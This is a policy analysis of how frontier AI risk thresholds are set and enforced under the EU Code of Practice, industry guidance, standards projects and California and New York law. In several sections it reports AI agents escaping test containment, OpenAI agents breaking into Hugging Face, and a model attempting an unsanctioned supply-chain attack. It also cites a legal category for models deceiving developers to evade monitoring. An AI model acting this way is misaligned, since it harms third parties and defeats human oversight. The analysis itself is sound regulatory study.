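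Small increases in risk could build up as well. A company has lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and doesn't have to write a six-monthly report on it. The reference can be an earlier model that has passed the full assessment, and the company may disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially raise the risk. Each model that passes can become the reference for its successor, so the accepted level of risk can rise with every release. The code doesn't allow the lighter duties if there are other reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased, but a gradual rise might be missed unless someone compares the new model with more than the last one.

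### How the text changed before July 2025

The drafters worked for nine months. The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 responses, and the second 336. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came out on 11 March. The AI Act required the final version by 2 May, but it came out ten weeks late.

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
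|---|---|---|
| Safety commitments | 16 | 10 |
| Decision to proceed | Comparing the risk with the criteria is to "inform" it | The provider proceeds only if the risk is acceptable |
| Protection of the weights | At least the third level of RAND's security scale, or equivalent | A goal set by the provider, with a minimum set of attackers |
| Outside assessment before release | A separate commitment, with an exception for sufficiently safe models | Part of the rules on evaluation, also with exceptions |
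| Retaliation against staff who report risks | A separate commitment not to retaliate | An example of a healthy risk culture |

The row on the decision may exaggerate the change, because it compares a headline commitment in the draft with a detailed measure in the final text. The final wording is still the strictest sentence in the chapter. It makes a release depend on the outcome of the assessment, whereas under the draft's commitment a company only had to take the outcome into account.

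On security, by contrast, the drafters replaced an external scale with a goal that each company sets for itself. But at a minimum, every company must aim to stop insiders and a group roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no prior access. This is the closest the chapter comes to a common numerical threshold, and it measures the attacker's resources rather than the model's capabilities. A company is exempt if its model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

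The requirements for tiers loosened during drafting. Under one earlier version, companies would, where possible, have used tiers on a fixed scale that was comparable across companies. LexisNexis described a draft from the months before May 2025 in which companies would separate acceptable tiers from unacceptable ones. The final text contains neither the common scale nor an explicit unacceptable tier. It requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, which could be a tier that requires only better filters. By March, the drafters had also dropped key performance indicators and said not to expect them in the final version. They strengthened the reporting duties instead.

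### The case for leaving the levels to companies

The drafters mention difficult trade-offs and legal constraints in their statement without listing them, but the principles in their third draft give more detail. The drafters wanted measures specific enough for companies to know how to comply, yet flexible enough to survive rapid technical change. They also wanted companies to compete in improving safety methods. A fixed score on a named test would have been specific enough but probably not flexible enough. In July 2025 no model had finished the simulated network attack that AISI used in 2026, and a year later at least five had.

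The choice of capabilities over risk estimates also follows advice that Markus Anderljung, one of the drafters, gave with Koessler and Schuett in 2024.

None of this explains why companies should also decide how much risk is acceptable. The Berkeley researchers argue that industry can't be trusted with that choice, and SaferAI's method assumes that a regulator will make it. They are right in principle, because the company profits from a release while other people would bear most of the harm. The code at least makes the company write down its tolerance and defend it to an authority that can fine it, which the Seoul commitments didn't do. The AI Office can also compare competitors' frameworks, including the unpublished parts. Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. If the office uses what it learns there to push lax companies towards stricter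 tiers, a rough common minimum could emerge without anybody writing one. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether this was happening, because a company has to publish only a summary, and only as far as that is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

Companies have also complained that the code demands too much. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The strongest evidence that it goes beyond the Act is Commitment 8, which covers board committees, risk officers and healthy risk culture. Article 55 mentions none of these. The drafters cite the article together with a recital, an explanatory passage that has no binding force of its own. But a company is unlikely to assess and reduce a catastrophic risk reliably if nobody in it has that job. A company that considers the commitment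 excessive can also satisfy Article 55 by other means instead of signing the code.

In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, Hugging Face welcomed the risk acceptance criteria because they make release decisions more transparent, but objected to two of the listed categories of systemic risk. It feared that including these categories, along with weaker transparency rules, would hurt smaller developers.

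The drafters wanted the chapter's scope to stay narrow. They warned that the Act's computation threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to raise it, consider capability thresholds, or make clear that it would enforce the duties only for risks at the frontier. Any of these changes would address the complaint about small developers much better than weakening the tiers for everyone.

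### Who signed, and how their published thresholds compare

In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI were not on the list. Many of the 21 make smaller or specialised models, so the safety chapter may never apply to them.

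Signatories give their tiers to the AI Office. By a rough check, their public policies alone would not satisfy Measure 4.1 in several places.

OpenAI's two cyber levels, High and Critical, have the right form because each describes what a model can do and triggers safeguards. But GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in September 2026, and OpenAI's 2025 framework has no higher level. The code requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, so OpenAI now needs a third level for cyber attack. The framework also has no level for persuasion, although harmful manipulation is one of the four risks for which the code requires tiers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has a similar gap, with no threshold for cyber attack.

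Both companies may have filled these gaps in the versions they send to Brussels. If they haven't, they are not following the code they signed. METR published a template in August 2025 for companies that want a framework based on the chapter, and it includes a section on timelines to higher tiers. Publishing any extra tiers the companies have written would take little effort and would let outsiders check the claim that frontier developers follow the code.

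### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. During that year the AI Office held technical talks with the companies about their methods. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, access a model to test it, and order a company to reduce a risk. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can also fine a provider up to €15 million, or up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million. On 11 September, after the summer's incidents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

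Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. A year earlier, the drafters had asked for 100 people in the AI safety unit alone, and for much higher pay to attract them. To check whether a company's tiers are appropriate, staff must understand its tests as well as the company's own engineers do, and they must do this for every large developer at once. The staff shortage therefore probably limits enforcement of Commitment 4 more than any gap in the wording.

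Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. A separate set on copyright and training data went to more than 30 companies.

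The companies replied, and on 6 November the office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Portuguese journalists that the companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission lacked complete information and had learned of some incidents from the press. She also said the companies sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

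The code's reporting rules have a weakness, because they give more time to companies that monitor their agents badly. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, but the period starts only when it learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI established this on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, so a report filed as late as 25 July could have been on time.

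The code covers a model's whole life, including development before it reaches the market, but some lawyers argue that the Act applies only to models already on sale. A Commission official replied that the rules would not apply during testing, but would once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened at Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes that this broad reading could set off the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies. If the lawyers are right, the Commission would find it hard to enforce a signatory's promise to stop developing a model whose risk is unacceptable. Even under the official's reading, the Act would apply to a failed test only after the failure had done damage.

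In an October interview carried by cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen also said that a company which calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. The code, however, lets a company sell a model with dangerous abilities if the safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI justified the restricted release of Astra this way. The Commission could test how far the two positions differ by asking OpenAI for its reasoning and publishing a judgement on it. The steps reported up to early December 2026 were all requests for information, and in November Virkkunen still described formal investigations as a possibility.

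### If a European standard follows

Under Article 55, a company can rely on the code only until a harmonised European standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, appears for the same duties. The third draft described the code as a possible "bridge" to such a standard, with updates to ease the change. Under a looser provision in the final text, signatories may be able to rely on international standards where these cover the chapter.

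The Act requires the Commission to request standards for high-risk AI systems and, as applicable, for general-purpose models. The Commission doesn't appear to have requested any for models with systemic risk. The current European draft on risk management, prEN 18228, is for AI systems and lets the provider decide what level of risk is acceptable.

A standard would have more legal weight than the code. Once the Commission had cited it in the Official Journal, a company that followed it would be presumed compliant unless the Commission showed otherwise. A company could still show compliance another way, as it can now.

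That extra weight makes the content of a standard matter more. If a committee copied Measure 4.1 unchanged, a company with lax tiers could claim the presumption, and the AI Office would find it harder to object than it does today. A standard with common tiers for even one risk, based for example on the number of completed attacks on an agreed network, would solve this problem for that risk. It would also need frequent revision. The drafters recommended reviewing the chapter about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A standard that took three years to write would be out of date when published unless it put the scores in an annex that the committee could revise quickly.

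## What do industry guidance and the new standards projects say about thresholds?

Best practice among frontier developers is one of the criteria for judging a company's tiers under the EU code. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that these developers support, publishes their shared account of that practice. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists six members as of June 2025 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), all of which had a frontier safety framework. xAI and the Chinese developers were not members, so the guidance reflects the practice of only part of the industry.

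The Frontier Model Forum publishes short issue briefs and longer technical reports, which companies are not required to follow. Its February 2025 brief, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, sets out its general view, which the June report develops. Separate papers cover biosafety thresholds (May 2025) and cyber attack (February 2026).

### Why the Forum prefers capability thresholds

In February the Forum compared four kinds of threshold, based on training computation, estimated risk, capability and outcomes.

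The Forum would use computation at most as a first filter, roughly as the EU uses its threshold of 10^25 operations. A threshold based on computation alone misses some small, dangerous models and makes evaluators examine large, harmless ones.

The Frontier Model Forum accepts that risk thresholds relate most directly to harm but, like Koessler and her co-authors, considers risk estimates too unreliable for now. It adds that setting a limit on risk involves value judgements, which people inside and outside the industry should discuss.

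The Forum calls capability thresholds "an effective compromise" because they are more closely tied to harm than computation thresholds and easier to measure than risk. They were already the most common kind of threshold. METR found them in every policy it studied in August 2024, though three of the twelve policies it counted in December 2025 had none. The Forum accepts that capability thresholds, used alone, can fail to account for how people will use a model after its release.

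Outcome-based thresholds come from Meta. The developer lists the outcomes it must not help cause and the scenarios that lead to them, then tests whether its model could "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. This approach is attractive because the outcomes stay the same while models change, and the developer doesn't have to forbid a skill that is also useful in medicine. However, the word "uniquely" has the same flaw as Meta's clause about "this particular model", since two equally capable models would both pass.

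The February brief left two questions for further research: how to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and how to use different kinds of thresholds together.

### A trigger, then a limit

The June report partly answers the second question by describing two thresholds that work in sequence. An "enabling capability threshold" is an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released the model without extra safeguards. Meta's example is PhD-level proficiency in biology, in a scenario that ends with a biological weapon. Once a model has the ability, the developer examines the model more thoroughly, adds safeguards and applies an "acceptable training or deployment threshold" to decide whether it may release the model or train it further. The decision depends on the model's capabilities, the expected strength of the safeguards and how well society could withstand misuse.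 The Frontier Model Forum favors this arrangement because developers avoid paying for safeguards years before they are needed but still start building them in time.

OpenAI applied both stages to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, first classing it as Critical for cyber attack and then judging that its safeguards made a release acceptable.

Developers can try to settle the first stage by testing. For the second, the Forum only quotes phrases from its members' policies, which say safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk (OpenAI), "appropriately mitigate" it (Amazon) or "effectively reduce potential harms" (Microsoft). An outsider with every test result for Astra still couldn't check whether OpenAI had applied its second threshold correctly, because that threshold doesn't specify a level of risk. The sequence is a sensible way to organise the decision, but it leaves the question of how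 much risk is too much to the second stage, where the guidance is vaguest.

Developers work out the enabling thresholds by threat modelling, in which analysts ask who might use a model to do harm and how. The analysts can start with a disaster, such as a cyber attack that crashes a financial market, and look for ways a model could contribute. Or they can start with something the model does well and ask how people might misuse it. The Forum thinks good threat modelling combines the two. The analysts then work out the details of the route using forecasts, expert surveys, workshops, tabletop exercises (simulated crises) and the history of similar technologies. They finish by listing the tasks the attacker must complete, the abilities a model would need to help with them, and the other tools the attacker would use.

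The Forum gives two examples of the result: helping people of low or moderate skill make known chemical weapons, and helping highly skilled people make new biological ones. These closely resemble Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower and higher weapons thresholds.

Developers can use threat modelling to decide what to test, but not what score is too high. In the invented case of Heron, the company and its competitor could share a threat model for attacks on hospitals, yet one would add safeguards at 7 successes in 50 and the other at 25. The Frontier Model Forum wants to narrow such differences. Its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* aims for standardised evaluation protocols, metrics for assessing capabilities and ways to test whether safeguards work. Its report on testing, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, describes emerging practice across the field and presents it as a snapshot, because the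 science is changing fast. So far the Forum's main guidance on thresholds offers a procedure, and the Forum has proposed no common number for either stage.

### Which dangers the guidance covers

The Frontier Model Forum suggests four features for developers to look for when deciding which risks should have thresholds. The model must add to the danger, compared with tools such as search engines. The harm must be severe and widespread. There must be a credible route to that harm, even if an unlikely one. The harm must also be so fast or so hard to reverse that a developer couldn't wait for warning signs before acting.

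For severity, the Forum mentions harm to many people or economic damage of "tens of billions of dollars", while acknowledging that developers share no standard figure. It also cites the British government's National Risk Register, under which an event is catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. California's SB 53 uses a figure of $1 billion in property damage, so a cyber attack that destroyed $5 billion of property could count as a catastrophe under Californian law but fall short of the Forum's figure. Even an agreed severity figure would not be enough to set a risk threshold, which also needs a probability.

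OpenAI has a similar list of features but, according to Ziosi and colleagues, also requires a risk to be measurable before tracking it. In their Berkeley manual, by contrast, Barrett and colleagues advise developers to track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet. The Forum was wise to leave measurability out, because loss of control is among the hardest risks to measure and among those that most need a plan made in advance.

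The Forum reports that agreement is forming on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyber attack; and advanced autonomous behaviour, which includes models pursuing their own aims or rapidly improving themselves. Each member's framework covered risks in at least two of these areas. The EU code, which many members have signed, requires tiers for a fourth area, harmful manipulation, that the Forum doesn't list.

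Developers face the question of a baseline before they set any threshold, because the first of the Forum's four features requires a model to be more dangerous than "existing tools". If those tools include other frontier models, a danger may drop out of a company's framework once enough competitors pose it too. The Forum's members use different baselines. In June 2025, Anthropic used the tools of 2023 for its first assessment of a model, Microsoft included the open-weight models then available, and Meta included other frontier models.

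The Forum doesn't choose between a fixed baseline and a moving one. It warns that a moving baseline invites "risk creep". Its objections to a fixed one are that cautious companies would fall behind less careful rivals, that companies might be unable to keep to it without an industry-wide or international standard, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The second objection is an argument for a standard, since a common fixed baseline would address it.

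The Forum suggests, as one option, that developers promise safeguards as strict as "the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information about their safeguards for others to match them. The effect depends on how the baseline is defined. Suppose that three developers' filters stop 95%, 90% and 60% of attackers. If the baseline is the weakest developer, the other two may relax to 60%. If it is the average, about 82%, the weakest has to improve, but the other two may still relax. A fixed threshold of 90% would be better for the public than either, because it would let the first developer relax only a little and force the third to improve a lot.

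The Forum says developers can be open about their thresholds. But it agrees with many of its members' critics that deciding which risks are acceptable in return for which benefits requires public debate and institutions that represent society.

### A formal project in the United States

In June 2026 the work moved from industry guidance into formal standardisation. The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), an ANSI-accredited body, is developing a "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". According to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the project addresses risks that the most advanced general-purpose systems may pose to public safety and security, such as advanced cyber attacks and biological threats. It is meant to cover risk management from finding risks to dealing with them.

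INCITS works by consensus and invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to take part. Rohit Israni, who chairs its AI committee and runs a company called CertientAI, promised "essential guardrails". Chris Meserole, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, also backed the project in the announcement. He was due to moderate a session on it at ANSI's summit in Denver on 29 July, with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Because it would include a government institute and a university critical of the developers, the session would draw on a wider range of views than the Forum's own reports.

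The project is designated INCITS 594202x. The "x" is a placeholder for a digit in the publication year, since the standard was unfinished and had no set date. ANSI's announcement includes no draft, timetable or threshold, and no draft appears to have become public since, so people outside the committee cannot yet tell whether the standard will contain thresholds.

The project will most likely produce a procedure that requires each developer to set capability thresholds but does not specify the levels. It calls its product a framework, the Forum's guidance leaves levels to each company, and a committee that must reach consensus will find it easier to agree on steps than on a score. Such a procedure would still improve on ISO/IEC 42001, which does not require an organisation to have any capability thresholds. It would also follow part of Pistillo's plan, though the Forum's June 2025 report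 contains only general areas of risk, not the list of precursors he wanted as a first step.

The word "unique" in the title could cause disputes. ANSI names cyber attack as an example, but criminals attacked computer networks long before AI, so the committee presumably means risks that frontier models make distinctly worse. It would then have to choose a baseline for comparison, and that choice would affect both the scope of the standard and its thresholds.

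### Where a threshold fits in a risk-management standard

Any formal standard will probably have to fit ISO's existing vocabulary. In October 2025, Ziosi and colleagues compared the frameworks of five companies with ISO-style standards step by step. This table sets out the main steps.

| Step | What the standards ask for | What the companies' frameworks do |
|---|---|---|
| Scope, context and criteria | Tests for judging the significance of a risk, set before the assessment | Set capability thresholds, mostly without a probability or severity |
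| Risk identification | A thorough process for finding risks | Mostly start from a short fixed list |
| Risk analysis | Likelihood and consequences, from several methods, with existing controls taken into account | Rely mainly on tests of the model |
| Risk evaluation | A comparison of the analysis with the criteria | Compare test results with the thresholds |
| Risk treatment | Justified measures, a plan and a check on the remaining risk | Name specific safeguards, but rarely explain how the company will put them in place |

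AI developers use "evaluation" to mean a test of a model, which belongs to the analysis step. In ISO's vocabulary, it means the later decision about whether the risk is acceptable. A developer could therefore run hundreds of model tests without making that decision.

Ziosi and colleagues put capability thresholds in the first row, where a standard has risk criteria. This works only if somebody has already connected the threshold to a risk. Suppose Heron's company has a risk criterion of at most a 1% chance a year of an attack that costs $500 million. It also has a rule that 4 successes in 50 simulated attacks put a model in the second tier. If a risk model shows that an AI model with that score would bring the yearly chance near 1%, the company can use the rule in place of the criterion and compare test scores directly with the rule's threshold. Without that risk model, the score can only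 trigger further analysis, and the company still needs a criterion for the final decision.

The Forum's two thresholds fit the process better if the enabling threshold serves as a trigger in the analysis and the acceptable deployment threshold serves as the risk criterion. If a committee copied companies' capability thresholds into the clause on risk criteria, it would make them official even though no one has shown that they keep risk within a limit.

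The frameworks lack other things that standards call for. They rarely describe how a company combines the results of different tests, or how reliable its knowledge of a danger is. Most are vague about whether the people responsible have enough staff and money. Under the standards, a company should also assess a risk before and after adding safeguards. Of the five companies, Microsoft does this explicitly, while others tend to combine choosing safeguards with deciding whether to release.

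ISO 14971, the medical device standard, lets a manufacturer reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically examining how the differences could affect hazards. The same rule could apply to AI. AI developers also rely on comparisons with similar models, but Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether the companies examine the differences in this way. The rule would also suit the EU code's lighter duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer".

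ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises the writers of safety standards, recommends that designers first make a product inherently safe, then add guards, and only then rely on warnings to users. For AI models, the nearest equivalent of the first step is to train a model without the dangerous knowledge, while filters and monitoring are guards. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing selected training data was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it. Developers' frameworks concentrate on guards, and a standard that followed Guide 51 would require developers to explain why they couldn't leave the dangerous ability out of the model.

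General standards such as ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 also have gaps. They don't explicitly cover reporting serious incidents, which some companies' frameworks do, and they rarely provide for outsiders to test a product. They seldom mention safeguards suited to AI, such as filters against misuse or releasing a model in stages. They also don't address a difficulty specific to AI models, which is that users can make them more capable by attaching tools. Some developers, including Google, test their models with such tools attached. Safety engineers have detailed techniques, such as fault trees and structured reviews of what could go wrong at each point in a process, but according to Ziosi and colleagues there has been little research on whether these techniques work for frontier AI.

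Their recommendations for future standards would fix a procedure and the form of the answer, while leaving both the test and the number open.

### A standard for testing

NIST has been preparing a standard for testing AI, under a project that produces "zero drafts", early texts for standards bodies to build on. Such a standard could make scores comparable, but it would not set an acceptable score. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) commented on the standard's outline on 12 September 2025.

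The Forum noted that NIST's outline recognised the difficulty of testing large models. Testers often can't prove mathematically that a large model will behave correctly, and their results are usually probabilities instead of a pass or fail. The Forum wanted more emphasis on the breadth of these models' abilities. Somebody testing a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays knows what to check, but somebody testing a frontier model first has to decide which abilities to look for.

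The Forum therefore asked for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose models, based partly on its own reports. The appendix would cover assessments of a model's relative capability, tests of the bottlenecks on the way to harm, and threat simulations. The Forum also wanted the standard to require specialists, such as virologists with laboratory experience, for tests of biological risk. It wanted NIST's text to go to the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI so that the same methods would apply internationally.

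Two of the Forum's smaller requests to NIST would matter a good deal for thresholds. It asked NIST to treat models and systems separately, because a product usually adds filters and other protections to the model inside it. To apply SaferAI's paired thresholds, a developer should measure the danger on the model without its safeguards, and then measure the safeguards on the product that users get. The Forum also asked NIST to say whether the standard was meant for conformity assessment, the formal check that a product or organisation meets a standard. Engineers can use their judgement in a test meant to find problems, but a certification test has to give the same result whoever runs it.

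Standardizing how testers measure capabilities would by itself remove some disagreements. Agents get further with more computing power, and AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit also changes how fast the best models appear to improve. If one company allows 10 million tokens per attempt and another allows 100 million, the same model could be under the threshold at the first and over it at the second. A testing standard could fix the token budget, the minimum number of runs and a rule for when to stop. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that runs a test until the estimate is precise enough. If NIST only told testers in its final text to choose suitable methods and record them, it would add another procedure and leave these settings to each tester.

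The Forum's request on marginal risk deserves more caution. The Forum wanted the standard to explain how to measure the risk a model adds relative to "other available applications and resources, including non-AI tools". These would include competitors' AI models, which invites the risk creep that the Forum had warned about three months earlier. NIST could avoid the problem by asking testers to report two results, one against current tools and one against the tools available on a fixed date.

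### The UK institute's plan

On 22 September 2026 the British prime minister told the UN General Assembly that the UK would work towards principles and standards for the most capable AI systems. Three weeks later AISI published its plan for the technical side, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The paper argues that recent progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, especially because risks now appear earlier, during model development.

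AISI had learned this from its own incident in 2026, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software that the eventual victims rely on). On 1 October AISI described how it had tightened the security of its tests and what it still had to do, and on 23 October it published an analysis of the model's behaviour. Developers' thresholds, and most of the guidance about them, focus on release. Practices for the development stage could also fill the gap that the EU code leaves on containment during training.

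The institute wants to work with developers and others on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and says it is not trying to impose requirements. The plan is a step before standardisation and focuses on technical practices and controls more than thresholds. Good controls would still need a trigger, since someone has to decide which models need stronger isolation during hacking tests.

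AISI belongs to an international network of government institutes that is closer to a shared way of measuring. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. In July 2026, AISI reported that the network had completed its first guidance on best practice in evaluation. China is not a member, so Chinese developers may continue to test by other methods. But the Chinese developer Moonshot AI has published the weights of Kimi K3, so any of the institutes can run the network's tests on that model without Moonshot's help.

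## What could make a threshold binding?

AISI's plan is voluntary, and so is nearly everything the Frontier Model Forum and the standards committees have written. A threshold binds a company only if an outsider can detect a violation and penalize the company for it. Legislators can require each developer to publish and follow its own thresholds, or write a law that refers to a standard. Auditors can check a developer against a threshold, and an industry body can discipline its members. The EU already backs its code of practice with a law and fines. Since 2025, US states, companies and the White House have tried weaker versions of these ideas.

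### State laws built on companies' own frameworks

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

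Such a developer must write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the developer defines its thresholds, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from using its models internally. When the developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the role outside assessors played in them. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the full text for five years.

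SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyber attack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
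- evaded the control of its developer or user

These figures set a severity but no probability, so the threshold depends on what counts as "material". One developer could dismiss a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 while another acts on 1 in 100,000, and both could claim to be applying the definition. The cyber clause may also exclude an attack on a power grid, however much damage it does, if a gang directs the model step by step, because the gang is then supplying human oversight.

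The definition handles baselines better. It excludes information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if that information comes from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore defend its model's answer by pointing to a textbook, but not by pointing to a competitor's chatbot.

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The final version aligns some key definitions with California's. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*) and removed a requirement for third-party audits (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE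 Act)*).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the thresholds | The developer | The developer |
| Outside audit | Not required, but the framework must describe the use of third parties | Not required, but the framework must cover third-party checks |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
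| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Power to write further rules on frontier developers | None for thresholds | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

From January 2027, New York will bar large developers from developing, deploying or running a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure on file, according to *New York S 8828*, PolicyRisk's summary of the bill. California has no such rule. If New York can refuse or suspend a disclosure, that power would worry a developer more than a fine of $1 million.

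Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the published safety framework as the common core of such state measures.

### Broken promises and weak ones

Critics of SB 53 can fairly say that it penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework but not for setting a weak threshold. The penalty clause covers a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and no clause sets a minimum for the framework's thresholds.

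Suppose three companies each have a model that completes a simulated cyber attack in 9 of 50 runs, and each releases it without filters.

| What the company's published framework promises | Has it broken the framework? |
|---|---|
| Filters from 7 successes in 50 | Yes |
| Filters from 25 successes in 50 | No |
| "Appropriate safeguards" for "significant" hacking ability | Hard to prove |

All three companies have done the same thing, but only the one with the strictest and clearest promise is plainly liable. A lawyer would therefore advise any of them to promise a higher number or avoid giving one.

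The claim needs two qualifications. First, a developer could be fined if its framework doesn't describe its approach to thresholds at all, because that framework wouldn't comply with the law. Second, SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the second company announced that its model posed no such risk when its own staff had concluded otherwise, the state's Attorney General could sue. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so it doesn't penalize a company for a threshold that is honest but lax.

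A developer can also loosen a threshold. It must publish a material change, with its reasons, within 30 days, but the change can take effect before then. The first company could raise its threshold from 7 to 25, release the model the same day, and publish the change and its reasons four weeks later. The legislature could easily close this gap by letting changes take effect only after the company has published them.

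SB 53's $1 million fine is small for the companies it covers. It is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest of them and 0.01% for a company with $10 billion in revenue, which the EU could fine up to $300 million. But SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations, and a court that counted each day of an unfiltered release separately could fine a company $30 million for a single month.

The best defence of SB 53 is that its drafters wanted evidence before setting limits. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the dilemma. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management but makes them disclose the evidence, which governments can then check and use to write better laws. John Bailey of the American Enterprise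 Institute similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

That was a reasonable position in 2025, when there were few serious incidents to learn from. The Carnegie report itself accepts that SB 53 shouldn't be the last word, and lists the choices that California still has to make in applying it. The one that matters most for thresholds is how detailed a framework must be. If the state accepts "appropriate safeguards" as a description, it will have very little to enforce. If it insists on test names and scores, it gets promises that a court can apply, but it also gives companies a stronger reason to promise little. Demanding detail works properly only together with a minimum. (One of the report's writers, Tino Cuéllar, has since become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and another, Michael Chen, has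 joined the California office that receives the incident reports.)

The "verify" half is currently the weaker one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants a federal law, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement of SB 53 would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that a release had skipped its filters would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

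### What a lawsuit can reach

California Attorney General Rob Bonta tried a different route on 16 November 2026, when he sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control while it ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The suit alleges a public nuisance and a breach of the state's unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

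SB 53 is a poor fit for the attack in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company. As far as anyone has reported, the attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident that a developer must report, and three of them require an injury, a death or a full catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the attack met none of these definitions and that it had no duty to report it.

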